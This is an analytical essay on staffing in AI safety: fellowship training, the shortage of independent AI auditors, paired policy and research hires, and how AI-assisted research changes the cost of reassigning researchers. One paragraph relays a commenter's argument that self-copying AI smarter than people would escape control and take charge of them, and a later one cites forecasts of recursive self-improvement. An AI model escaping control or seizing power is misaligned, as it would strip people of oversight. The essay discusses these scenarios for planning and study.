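Research training may not produce planners either. In a May 2026 post, someone who had talked one-to-one with about 75 fellows at five programmes argued that a large share of them could not explain a threat model (how AI would cause a catastrophe) without appealing to what respected people believe. The writer knew more governance fellows than technical ones, and was more confident that the claim held for governance.

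The post blamed the way fellowships work. A fellow picks up the prevailing opinions, chooses a project quickly and has to produce a paper before the programme ends, so nobody makes time for basic questions. In an established science this does little harm, because a chemist can do useful work without having thought about why chemistry matters. In AI safety the basic questions are still open, and a fellow who can't say why alignment is hard can't tell whether a project on it is worth doing. The writer admitted to having much the same weakness.

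The comments show why a planner would need such an account. One reader argued that anything smarter and cheaper than people, and able to learn and copy itself, will end up in charge of them, much as humans ended up in charge of chimpanzees. On this view, even a well-designed system would eventually escape control, so the only safe course is not to build it. Others replied that an AI that really did what people wanted would stop copying itself when told to, and that people might build a superintelligence to answer a single question and then shut down. The choice between a ban and more alignment research depends on who is right, much as Ben Pace argued in 2018. A planner who knows only that experts are worried has no basis for choosing.

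All this is based on one person's impressions of private conversations, with no count of how many fellows failed to explain themselves. Asking each fellow to write a page on the subject would be an easy check. The post also conceded that understanding might come from doing research with good mentors. If so, many of the fellows will outgrow their confusion, and an employer looking for a planner should prefer someone with a few more years of experience.

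In a separate discussion about generalists, a commenter worried less about individuals than about the field. The commenter wrote that generalists can rely on specialists unless the specialists have all overlooked the same fundamental problem, in which case adding capable people would just speed up work on the wrong questions. Another participant answered that generalists could take over routine work, giving specialists time to ask whether they were on the right path. That would help only if the specialists used the time that way, and the May post gives some reason to doubt that they would.

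### Technical people are scarce too

Not every kind of researcher is easier to find than a generalist. Several American states have considered laws under which independent organisations would audit AI companies. The strictest, a bill in Massachusetts, would require a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety practices, and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many expect.

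The testing organisation METR has already had trouble hiring. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in summer 2026 that it could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year.

Auditing the AI companies would take few people. METR's examination of Anthropic that autumn took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Three evaluations of that size a year at each of five companies would occupy eight or nine people. The true figure would be higher, because METR studied a single question and an auditor would have to cover every catastrophic risk. Auditing probably needs people with years of experience,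 whom companies will trust with unreleased models. If research fellows could do the job, a field that trains more than 2,000 of them a year should be able to find a few dozen auditors.

This is compatible with what Kairos and Constellation reported. Their research vacancies were at nonprofits and think tanks, and they said the shortage of strong researchers was far from solved. Junior researchers may be plentiful while senior ones are as rare as senior managers. If so, an organisation that needs a planner could take on a junior researcher without setting research back much, but that person might not yet be able to explain a threat model.

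Two of the residents nevertheless set up the Longitude DC Intensive, a programme to interest technical people in policy. It was to bring 15 of them, early or midway in their careers, to Washington for eight days to learn how policy work is done and meet people who do it. Its organisers thought far too few technical safety specialists were helping the US government prepare for advanced AI. By November, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed the programme among the ways into the field. An eight-day visit can help a researcher decide whether to move into policy, and is much easier than taking a job and leaving it.

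### Pairing instead of converting

An organisation can also hire one person for each kind of knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, made two such appointments in June 2026 and announced them in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Kim was an early employee of xAI, where he led work on research infrastructure and on tools for the later stages of training its Grok models. As president, he is to lead the center's research, strategy and dealings with policymakers.

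The center also set up a Frontier Security Institute in Washington to explain advanced AI to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its head, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy and commanded a destroyer. He then advised the defense secretary on China and technology security, and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The institute plans to start with questions such as how to secure advanced models and how military users should test them.

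Neither appointment took a leading researcher away from alignment. Kim had been helping to build more capable models at xAI, so safety research lost little or nothing when he left, and Harris had never been a researcher. But the arrangement depends on its San Francisco and Washington halves understanding each other. Besides Harris, the announcement names three senior staff at the institute: a former acting commerce secretary, a computational social scientist from the RAND research organisation, and a communications specialist. It mentions nobody there who has built AI models. When a general asks whether a safeguard works, staff in Washington will have to get the answer from San Francisco, and at least one of them will need to know enough to ask the question properly.

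An announcement like this lists qualifications but not results, so it can't show whether pairing works better than turning researchers into planners. It does show that a well-known safety organisation could fill two senior posts without using its researchers, and both posts involve a good deal of planning.

### When AI does part of the research

Another reason Kairos and Constellation gave for training generalists was that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work. If it does, the value given up by moving a researcher to other work will change, though it isn't obvious whether it will rise or fall. An hour of human research may be worth less because machines can do the same work, or more because a researcher can use the hour to direct a hundred machines.

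The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help.

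The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Safety research has some of these tasks, such as measuring whether a training method still works despite contrary examples, but deciding which methods are worth testing is much less clear-cut.

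Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) assumed that the code was as good as before and estimated, under each of several standard economic models, that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagreed.

The argument depends on how far code can replace other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and thought in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding would only let them do twice as many projects, with twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much code, either the extra code is worth less or they are using it to replace some of the thinking, for example by trying ten ideas instead of working out which is best. One commenter on Kwa's note described the first possibility.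 Their team could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

This changes how much a team loses when a researcher leaves to plan. For the team of ten researchers that produces 100 units of work a year, half of them useful, the table shows how large the useful share must become to make up for the loss.

| What AI does | Total output | Share needed if an average researcher leaves | Share needed if the star leaves |
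|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 56% | 71% |
| Doubles everyone's output | 200 | 56% | 71% |
| Adds 100 units that depend on nobody in the team | 200 | 53% | 59% |
| Multiplies the star's output by five and everyone else's by two | 290 | 54% | over 100% |

If everyone's output doubles, the team still loses the same fraction of its work when someone leaves, so a faster pace alone is no argument for or against moving researchers. If AI does research on its own, the team loses a smaller share of its work by moving either researcher, and the reduction is much larger for the star. If the star gains most from AI, no plan could make up for losing the star, while an average researcher is slightly easier to spare than before. The comment about product ideas is some evidence for this last case, since people with unusually good ideas gain the most when testing an idea takes almost no effort.

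The table assumes that half of AI's work is useful too. If instead AI produces many results and only a fifth of them matter, someone who can pick those out becomes more valuable. Picking them out is a planner's job, but it may take a researcher's judgement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers can't test their ideas without computers, and computers have nothing worth running without researchers. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The argument uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double progress, and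 doubling labour would raise progress by only 46%.

The model describes AI companies, but something similar probably holds for safety research that needs large experiments. A nonprofit with little computing power would then gain less from AI assistants than a company would, and moving its researchers to other work would set research back less. Dividing limited computing power among safety projects would also become one of the most important decisions in the field. That decision is part of planning, and whoever makes it has to understand what each experiment could show.

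AI could automate generalists' work too. Residents spent part of their summer writing job descriptions, proofreading and building software to match candidates with jobs, and AI can already do much of each task. It is less likely to replace someone whom officials have known for years, or who takes responsibility when a programme goes wrong. So the argument from automation, like the interview study, favours experienced people with outside contacts. It gives less support to newcomers on a three-month course.

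Timing may matter more than any of these considerations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude, Anthropic's AI, leads the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) A researcher who took a 24-month government post now would return at the end of 2028. Geoffrey Irving could go back to alignment research after two years because the work was still there. If Todd's extrapolation is right, someone who leaves today may give up the last years in which people do most of the research, including the months when each of them directs the most AI systems. They would also be in government when it most needed someone who understood what was happening.

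Outsiders will find it hard to tell which row of the table applies. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. An organisation can learn something from its own work by tracking how much its useful output drops when a particular researcher is away for a month and its AI systems keep running.
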